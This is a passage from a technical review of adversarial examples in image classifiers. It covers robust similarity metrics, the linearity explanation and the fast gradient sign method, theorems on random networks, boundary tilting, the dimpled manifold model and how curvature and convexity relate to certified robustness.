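Several researchers have tried to build measures that avoid this problem. E-LPIPS, published in 2019, averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the two images, so each comparison requires running the network many times. Ghildyal and Liu tested it with images they had made to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. Shifting pixels slightly reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG. When they also changed the colour values, this rose to 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. Averaging therefore helped against the combined change but not against pixel shifts alone. These attacks did not target E-LPIPS directly, so an attack designed for it might reverse more of its judgements.

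LipSim, the last row of the earlier table, limits how far the network can stretch a distance. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the final representation f(x) has a length of exactly 1. The distance between pictures x and y is d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y). Adding a perturbation δ to x therefore changes it by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ × 1 ≤ ‖δ‖.

The limit is stricter still for a near-copy. The LipSim distance between two representations of length 1 is half the square of their Euclidean distance, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can move a picture at most 0.125 from the original. Any different picture whose LipSim distance from the original is above 0.125 is therefore always farther away than the near-copy.

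Ghazanfari and colleagues also derive a guarantee for triplets, each made up of a reference image and two candidates. If the distances from the reference to the two candidates differ by M, no perturbation of the reference shorter than M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖ can change which candidate is closer, where f(x₀) and f(x₁) are the candidates' representations. For example, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the candidates' representations are 0.8 apart, the guarantee covers any perturbation shorter than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

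LipSim's guarantees come with poorer agreement with people. It disagreed with them on 14.4% of unaltered triplets, compared with 3.8% for DreamSim. The guarantees are also modest. Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove that 62.9% of LipSim's judgements were correct and would stay so under changes of length 0.14, but only 11.2% under changes of length 0.42. Their attack at 0.5 left agreement at 82.9%, so the true share of judgements that would withstand all changes of this size could lie anywhere in a wide range. They could raise the guaranteed share by training for larger margins, with a further loss of a few points in agreement on unaltered triplets.

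When Croce and colleagues tested published versions of LipSim, agreement fell to between 27% and 53% for changes with an L2 length of 3, and to between 9% and 33% for changes within an L∞ limit of 4/255. The second limit allows an L2 length of about 6, well beyond the lengths for which LipSim offers much proof. In the image filter, LipSim recognised at most 66% of unaltered unsafe pictures, compared with 92% for CLIP.

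Croce and colleagues got better results by further training CLIP and DINO on adversarial examples. One method, FARE, finds the perturbation that moves an image's representation farthest from the one the original network gave it, then adjusts the weights to reduce that movement. Another, TeCoA, trains CLIP to give perturbed ImageNet images the correct label.

| Measure | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, 4/255 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, 4/255 |
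|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but here it raised the networks' agreement with people. Croce and colleagues suggest that it makes the networks rely less on fragile patterns and more on meaningful ones. The reverse failure also became milder. When they altered a grey image to match a representation from CLIP with FARE, they got recognisable pictures instead of noise. But on BAPPS, where the candidates differ more subtly, the attack still reversed most judgements.

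Both methods also reduced CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images in ImageNet and 13 other classification tests. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested different versions of CLIP inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. Under attacks limited to 4/255, the model's caption score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, fell from 121.3 to 12.9 with ordinary CLIP but only from 108.7 to 67.2 with FARE. The loss on unaltered images was proportionally larger when the model had to read text in a picture, where it scored 42.9 with ordinary CLIP and 31.0 with FARE. Reading depends more on fine detail than captioning does, and a network trained to ignore small changes may lose some of that detail.

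## Are networks brittle because they behave almost linearly?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are highly non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, where invisible changes to thousands of inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, with one weight for each pixel value. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε · sign(w), and it raises the score by

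ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together the changes add 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The aligned change is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective. A random pattern would typically have to change each value by about 443 levels to shift the score by 0.96, but the whole range is only 255. The ratio is somewhat lower when the weights differ in size. For normally distributed weights, it is about 0.8√n, or 44.

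Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary image file discards differences smaller than one brightness level, so a sensible classifier should ignore them too. A linear classifier cannot, because it adds them up across all the pixels. They compare this to "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

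Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A ReLU is linear except where it switches on or off. The older sigmoid unit flattens at both ends, but practitioners tune networks to keep it mostly in its nearly straight middle.

### The fast gradient sign method

If a network's loss J is almost linear near an image, then J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J, where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the most damaging perturbation within the limit is

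η = ε · sign(∇J).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues needs many. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on such a classifier that told 3s from 7s, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. The table gives their results for classifiers with ten classes. Maxout networks are built from units that output the largest of several weighted sums.

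| Classifier | ε | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These perturbations are not tiny. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 gray levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values after their rescaling. However, changing each value in one ImageNet photograph by about one level made GoogLeNet label it differently.

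Training on aligned changes also protected a network better than training on random ones. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method lowered a maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel only lowered it to 86.2%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. Averaging twelve networks did not help much either, as an attack on the whole group caused an error of 91.1%.

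If linearity is the cause, strongly non-linear networks should resist adversarial examples better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. But the network's output is nearly flat far from the stored patterns, so a single gradient step may understate how easy it is to fool. Goodfellow's team could not train deeper networks of this kind well, and concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

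### The linear account of transfer

On this view, a perturbation only has to point broadly along the gradient and be large enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the size ε of a perturbation along the gradient sign for one MNIST image, the logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Misclassified images therefore fill broad regions, and two networks' regions can easily overlap.

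Different networks often choose the same wrong label for an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples with a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Two classifiers choosing independently and evenly among nine wrong labels would agree about 11% of the time, so even the RBF network shared many of the maxout network's mistakes.

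The result fits the proposal for MNIST, but the proposal is harder to extend to ImageNet. If each network were close to one shared linear classifier, the networks' gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles.

### Larger images and larger gradients

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that εmn grows only as √n, rather than in proportion to n as it might appear, because the average weight m shrinks as n grows. Before training, programmers normally choose random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to a unit, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. This makes m shrink as 1/√n. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many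 values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the effect of a given ε should be 7 times as large, not 49.

A deep network's loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, with random starting weights, this sum grows as √n for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

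They then tested trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 and training a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, but the sum of the slopes still grew in proportion to √n and the networks became easier to fool. The images were enlarged by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, so this growth must come from the networks. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

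In a separate comparison of CIFAR-10 networks trained by several methods, a network's average gradient size almost determined how vulnerable it was to PGD. Penalising large gradients during training also worked about as well as adversarial training. These results are good evidence that the linear approximation captures most of the effect for very small changes. The changes in this comparison were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels, and those in the tests of image size to only a fifth of a level.

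Gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to go back to behaving as they did with their random starting weights. If so, results about random networks may help us understand trained ones.

### Proofs for random networks

Consider a linear score w·x with random weights and two classes, separated by the sign of the score. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any given image, so the score is small, typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. The gradient is w itself, so the boundary is about

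(‖w‖‖x‖/√n) / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖/√n

away. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 1.8% of the image's length.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that many random deep networks have adversarial examples at this distance, up to logarithmic factors, and that a gradient search will find them. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. It applies to any collection of images, unlike arguments from concentration of measure, which depend on how the images are spread through a high-dimensional space.

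A later proof by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, relaxed the earlier conditions by allowing the hidden layer to be wider than the input. It showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. When images are scaled to a length of √n, the output and the gradient are both around 1 in size, but the gradient changes by only about 1/√n per unit of distance. A step of length 1 therefore crosses the boundary before the gradient changes much. For ReLU networks, one fixed direction works for most images, much like a universal perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues present the result as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation.

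Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers. But they also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, covered a wider range of activation functions.

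All these networks are fully connected, whereas image classifiers are often convolutional. Daniely, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but at a greater distance than ‖x‖/√n and without a method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to this order and showed that a single gradient step suffices. Their proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability:

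1. The output is small. Its size is at most some constant a, because the random contributions to it largely cancel.
2. The gradient is large. Its length is at least some constant C, because each layer passes on enough of a change in its input.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, it changes by at most C/3.

Suppose a = 1 and C = 0.5, and the output starts at 1 with a gradient of length exactly 0.5. A step of length 2a/C = 4 straight down the gradient would lower the output by 2 if the slope stayed the same. The slope can weaken by at most a third along the way, so the output falls by at least 4/3, to −1/3 or below, which changes its sign and therefore the label.

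The third step is the hardest to prove. Daniely and Mehalel must show that a small change in the image doesn't grow much as it passes through the layers. They use a Fourier transform to split each convolutional layer into many small pieces that act independently, then bound how far each piece can stretch a vector. In a large image, each inner unit also has little influence on the output, so changes in the slopes of the activation functions barely alter the whole gradient.

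The step length doesn't grow with the image, while the length of a typical image grows as √n, so the relative change shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. These include smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. The theorem also requires that the number of channels (the separate sets of values a layer computes at each position) not grow too much from layer to layer.

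The constants in the proof are very loose. For a network with one convolutional layer and a common smooth version of the ReLU, the proof guarantees only that the step is shorter than about 29,500, while an image of 224 × 224 pixels with values no larger than 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem therefore describes how the distance scales for very large inputs but gives no useful guarantee for ordinary photographs.

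### Where curvature matters

If a two-class network were exactly linear, further gradient steps could not improve on the first, but in practice they often do. When Wang, Ge and colleagues limited changes to 16/255, ten steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained to resist one-step attacks remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps, and that explaining why in theory is still a challenge. The gradient must change direction within the limit, and training on one-step examples can leave the network vulnerable in directions that the first gradient doesn't show.

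How well a linear approximation describes a network depends largely on the size of the change to the image. DeepFool reaches a nearby decision boundary in only a few linear steps, and the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues at about one intensity level also fit a linear approximation. The approximation fails at sixteen levels, which is far beyond the minimal perturbation for an ordinary ImageNet network. It can also fail for smaller changes when the goal is more demanding, as it did when Sabour and colleagues tried to match one photograph's representation to another's.

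### Trained networks are not random

The ‖x‖/√n rule predicts the size of adversarial perturbations for trained networks surprisingly well. The table compares its predictions with the average perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with DeepFool, with sizes given as a share of the image's length.

| Network | Number of input values | Predicted, 1/√n | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
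| Two CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| CaffeNet | 154,587 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.19% |

Some of this agreement is luck, because the theorems give the distance only up to an unknown constant. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, after scaling the images to a length of 28. The rule predicts a distance of about 1, and most of the adversarial examples were a few units from the original images.

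Two later results try to extend the proofs to trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer networks whose weights stay very close to their random starting values, a regime called lazy training. They proved that one gradient step still fools such networks, even if they classify new images well, and that adversarial training cannot help as long as the weights stay that close. The proof requires a hidden layer of at least n^2.4 units, where n is the number of input values, which is about 230 million units for a CIFAR-10 image. It also doesn't cover networks whose weights move far from their starting values, and in the experiments robust accuracy rose as the weights were allowed to move further.

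Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, let the weights move freely but assumed that all the training images lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Training then changes the first-layer weights only within that subspace. In every direction at right angles to it, the weights keep their random starting values, and the network responds to changes that never occur in its data. The gradient in those directions has a length of at least

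√( ½ × share of units active × share of directions outside the subspace ).

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay entirely within those directions and half the units were active, the gradient in the remaining directions would have a length of at least 0.48. But real images also vary a little in those other directions, so training changes the weights there somewhat. The proof that the label changes has a stricter condition, which allows at most eight hidden units for images of this size.

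This mechanism suggests that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, should make the network less sensitive outside the subspace. Melamed and colleagues proved that both can help in their setting, and their experiments suggest that this also holds for deeper networks.

### Why near-linearity is not enough

The √n ratio compares an aligned perturbation with a random one. Whether the aligned perturbation changes the label depends on how large the score was to begin with. In the CIFAR-10 example, it shifted the score by 0.96. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.5 in every value, and each difference has the same sign as its weight. Their scores then differ by 0.5 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 15.4, so a boundary halfway between them is 7.7 from each. The perturbation covers only an eighth of that distance, although the classifier is linear. Adding more pixels of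 the same kind doesn't help the attacker, because the gap between the classes grows as fast as the effect of the perturbation.

Near-linearity explains how tiny changes can add up, why random noise of the same size does so little, and why one or two gradient steps often reach a nearby boundary. But the boundary is nearby only if the weights also respond strongly to patterns that contribute little to the difference between the classes. Random weights do this because they are nearly at right angles to any image. Training is supposed to align the weights with the differences between classes, so near-linearity alone cannot explain why trained networks remain so sensitive to other patterns. Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting explanation starts from this objection.

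## Are networks brittle because they are not convex?

Near-linearity does not explain why the decision boundaries of trained networks lie so close to ordinary photographs. Another possible explanation is non-convexity. The term has three meanings in this research, and each supports a different claim about brittleness.

### Three meanings of "non-convex"

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function x² is convex, while a function with two separate valleys is not. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a disc but not of a ring.

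A deep network's training loss is a non-convex function of its weights, so training can end in many different local minima. Networks might be brittle because training ends in poor ones.

A network's score for a class is a function of the image, with the weights held fixed. If the score is non-convex, it can fall faster than a linear estimate from its gradient, so the decision boundary may be closer than that estimate implies. Non-convexity also makes the nearest adversarial example hard to find, so Szegedy and colleagues could only approximate it.

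A decision region is the set of images to which a network gives the same label. If the region is not convex, mislabeled images can lie between correctly labeled ones, which fits the early idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

A network's score can be a convex function even if the region it assigns to a class is not convex. For example, the score x₁² + x₂² − 1 is convex. It is negative inside a disc, which is a convex region, and positive everywhere outside the disc, which is not a convex region. Even when a region is convex, all of its points can be close to the boundary. A slab 0.01 thick is convex, but no point inside it is more than 0.005 from the boundary.

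### Linear classifiers and tilted boundaries

A linear softmax classifier is convex in all three senses. Its cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights, its logits are linear in the image, and its decision regions are convex sets with flat sides. Yet Szegedy and colleagues fooled one on MNIST with about the same average distortion they needed to fool their deep networks. Adversarial examples therefore don't require non-convexity.

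Tanay and Griffin object that this comparison mixes two kinds of perturbation. Perturbations for linear classifiers on MNIST are visible, and in the task of telling 3s from 7s they resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. GoogLeNet's perturbations on photographs are barely visible and look like noise. But Tanay and Griffin also show that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples of this second kind, through what they call boundary tilting.

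Suppose an image has only two values. The first averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs. The second averages 0 in both and typically varies by only 0.001. One classifier uses the sign of x₁, so its boundary is 1 away from the average cat. Another uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. For ordinary images the extra term is only about 0.1 in size, so the two classifiers disagree only when x₁ is already close to zero. But the second classifier's boundary is just

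1 / √(1² + 100²) ≈ 0.01

from the average cat. Lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 turns the average cat into a "dog". Ordinary images almost never vary that much in x₂, so a test set would not reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each one is half the gap between them times the cosine of this angle. In the example, the angle is 89.4 degrees. They also calculate that a tilt can have little effect on ordinary accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary to less than a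 sixth of what it was.

They then looked for tilting in support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to leave a wide gap on either side of the boundary. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation, which keeps the weights small, raised the angle from about 4 to about 83 degrees. Accuracy on new digits was highest at intermediate levels of regularisation. With the weakest regularisation, the classifier relied heavily on directions in which the digits vary little, and the perturbations that fooled it became smaller and more like noise.

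Rescaling the data beforehand so that every direction varied equally had a more extreme effect. Tanay and Griffin's classifier then got only 1.5% of new digits wrong, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the label it assigned, and even random noise could do so. A classifier can therefore be convex in every sense and accurate on new images, yet almost arbitrarily fragile.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also makes deep networks fragile, through a non-linear form of tilting. Overfitting cannot be the whole cause. If each network tilted its boundary to fit chance patterns in its own training images, networks trained on different images should tilt in different directions. But Szegedy and colleagues found that amplified perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

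*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes that adversarial training removes the tilt. It reports that training against stronger attacks brought a network's adversarial examples closer to the data manifold, the thin set that natural images are assumed to lie near. This result is expected if the boundary became steeper relative to the data, but it does not show that tilting was the original cause of the brittleness.

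### Boundaries that run alongside the data

Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that the decision boundary runs mostly alongside the data manifold, whereas a tilted boundary cuts through it between the classes. In their account, training first pulls the randomly placed boundary close to the manifold, usually quickly. It then slowly bends the boundary into shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side.

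Suppose all natural images lie on a horizontal line, with cats and dogs alternating at a spacing of 1. The classifier's boundary follows this line, dipping 0.01 below each cat and rising 0.01 above each dog. Everything above the boundary is labeled "cat" and everything below it "dog", so every natural image gets the right label. But moving a cat down by slightly more than 0.01 makes it a "dog", although the nearest real dog is 1 away. The change points away from all natural images, which would explain why perturbations look like noise and not like the other class.

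The wavy boundary makes both regions non-convex, but the classifier in this model is fragile because the boundary follows the data so closely. If the dimples were 0.5 deep, the regions would be just as non-convex and the boundary would be up to 50 times as far from the data.

Shamir and Melamed's experiments on synthetic and natural data support the model. Perturbations confined to the manifold behaved very differently from those that left it.

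Transfer is harder to explain with this model. In the example, a second network could put "cat" below the line and "dog" above it and still classify every natural image in the same way. A perturbation that moves a cat down would then fool the first network but push the image deeper into the second network's "cat" region. If the sides were random, perturbations would often fail on networks trained from other random starting weights. Gupta and colleagues found that their perturbations worked about as well on such networks, although the perturbations were large. The model therefore needs another reason why different networks would put "cat" on the same side. The proof by Melamed and colleagues about data in a flat subspace has a similar gap, because it attributes the sensitivity outside the subspace to the random starting weights.

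### The decision regions of deep networks

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examines the shape of a deep network's decision regions by looking for paths that connect two images with the same label without leaving that label's region. The method tries a straight line first. If part of the line has another label, the method takes the midpoint. If the midpoint also has the wrong label, the method moves it by the smallest change that restores the right one. It then repeats the process between that point and each image.

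Researchers tested CaffeNet on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example made from an image of a different class, and a photograph and random noise altered to get the same label. The method found a path between the two images every time. For this network, adversarial examples seem to belong to the same large regions as the photographs whose labels they share. This is not proof, because the researchers checked the label only at sample points along each path.

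The regions of images that a network gives the same label are connected but not convex. A random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually lost it. Losing the label isn't necessarily a mistake, because a blend of five cat photographs may be a blur in which nobody would see a cat. Even a perfect classifier should therefore not have convex regions.

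Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image, and the most curved looked like small striped patches. The researchers collected 200 of these shared directions in the 3,072-dimensional image space and measured how much of various image changes lay in the space they span.

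| Change to the image | Share of its length within the 200 directions |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.09–0.10 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.60–0.64 |

A value of 0.64 means that about 41% (0.64²) of the perturbation's squared length lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. The networks also made many more errors when noise lay within these curved directions than outside them. Differences between photographs lie mostly outside these directions, which helps explain why a blend of two photographs usually keeps its label even though adversarial examples are close by.

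In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the boundary in more directions at once. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. For an ordinary network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. They also tested random mixtures of these directions, though they could count only those that kept all pixel values within their legal range. The boundary was usually close in these mixtures too. They conclude that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets.

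They also found that the boundary was saddle-shaped at every point they examined, bending one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. A convex region cannot have a saddle on its boundary, so neither of the regions that meet there is convex. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images, but it still curved both ways, so a network can become more robust without its regions becoming convex.

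### Narrow networks and forced connections

Disconnected regions can even be an advantage. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that some narrow networks must connect all the images they give one label, even when the true class consists of separate groups. The theorem applies if no layer is wider than the layer before it, so that none is wider than the input. The weight matrices must have full rank, and the activation function must rise continuously through all real numbers, as the leaky ReLU does. (The leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.)

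The proof works backwards from the output. In the last inner layer, each class occupies a convex region with flat sides, so the region is in one piece. Undoing an activation function of this kind bends the region without tearing it. Undoing a full-rank weight matrix that maps to the same number of dimensions or fewer extends the region along any directions the matrix ignores, which also keeps it in one piece. Repeating these steps back to the input shows that the images in each class form a region that is in one piece.

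To show how this can cause errors, Nguyen and colleagues made two classes from a single handwritten 1. The "red" class contained rotations of at most 5 degrees in either direction, and the "blue" class contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, so the blue class had two separate parts. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 units, the same width as the input. It classified every training image correctly, but by the theorem, the two parts of the blue region had to be connected. They found a path between the parts that passed through an adversarial example made from a red image. The network labeled every image they sampled along this path "blue" with high confidence, although many looked red.

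This explains only why some misclassified images must exist. A connection can be narrow and far from most photographs, and the theorem doesn't limit how far it is from any of them. The theorem also fails for networks with ordinary ReLUs. One hidden layer one unit wider than the input can produce separate regions, and many image classifiers are much wider than that. For example, a first convolutional layer with 64 channels can turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536.

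### Does curvature bring the boundary closer?

Curvature could still make a network more fragile. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples and found that the curvature of its loss, as a function of the image, fell sharply. Before this training, an attack of one gradient step within 4/255 left accuracy at 38.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 0.2%. Afterwards the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, which is consistent with extra steps helping an attacker little when the loss is nearly linear.

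They then approximated the loss near an image by its slope and curvature. Let g be the gradient, c the rise in loss needed to change the label, and ν the greatest upward curvature in any direction. Under this approximation, the minimal perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is almost zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.2 when ν is 40. The gradient at the image is the same in each case, but with more curvature the loss steepens faster and reaches the threshold sooner. The formula gives the exact distance if the gradient points in the most curved direction. In practice, the cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for the ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

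Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature itself makes a network robust by training networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD within 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
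|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which is stronger evidence that curvature contributes to fragility than a correlation between the two would be. A hundred PGD steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free search lowered it no further. These tests make gradient masking less likely, but they predate AutoAttack, which often finds errors that PGD misses.

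This result is compatible with the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are fragile because they are too linear, since slope and curvature both affect fragility. With no curvature, the distance to the boundary is c/‖g‖, so a perfectly linear network is fragile if its slope is steep. Curvature can shorten that distance further. A robust network needs a gentle slope that stays gentle throughout the perturbation budget.

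Robustness doesn't require a convex loss. In the formula, upward curvature of the loss, as in a convex function, brings the boundary closer. CURE penalises both upward and downward curvature, which makes the loss more linear.

### What a convex score guarantees

Convexity is useful when it applies to the score of the class that needs protection. Suppose g(x) is the score of a two-class classifier, convex in the image, and positive for the correct class. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any perturbation δ

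g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖\* ‖δ‖.

Here ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, which gives the largest change in the tangent that a perturbation of length 1 can cause. For L2 perturbations it is the L2 norm of the gradient, and for L∞ perturbations it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The score therefore stays positive whenever

‖δ‖ < g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*.

Take g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 again, at the point (1, 1). The score is 1 and the gradient is (2, 2), which has an L2 length of 2.83. Without any search, this gradient is enough to prove that the boundary is at least 1/2.83 = 0.35 away in L2. The true distance is 0.41. For L∞, the guaranteed distance is 1/4 = 0.25 and the true distance is 0.29.

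The guarantee covers only the positive class. At (0.5, 0), inside the disc, the score is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the same formula would give a safe distance of 0.75. The boundary is only 0.5 away. The formula fails here because the tangent limits how fast a convex score can fall but not how fast it can rise. The guarantee would hold for both classes only if the score were both convex and concave, and therefore linear.

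*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to problems where only one class needs protection. A spammer, for instance, wants the filter to accept spam and has no reason to make it block ordinary mail. A feature-convex network computes features of the image, φ(x), and then a convex score of those features. If φ stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the guaranteed distance for the image is the guaranteed distance for the features divided by L.

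A ReLU network's score is convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a ReLU applied to a convex function. The resulting guarantees matched or exceeded the best existing ones for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and were competitive for L2 and L∞. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that such networks should be able to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs much better than they do in practice, and leaves closing that gap to future work.

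Convexity makes it easy to prove how far an image must move before its label changes, but that distance can still be short. The tilted classifier x₁ + 100x₂ is convex and gives the average cat a score of 1, but its gradient has a length of about 100, so the guaranteed distance is only about 0.01. Because the score is linear, this is also the true distance.

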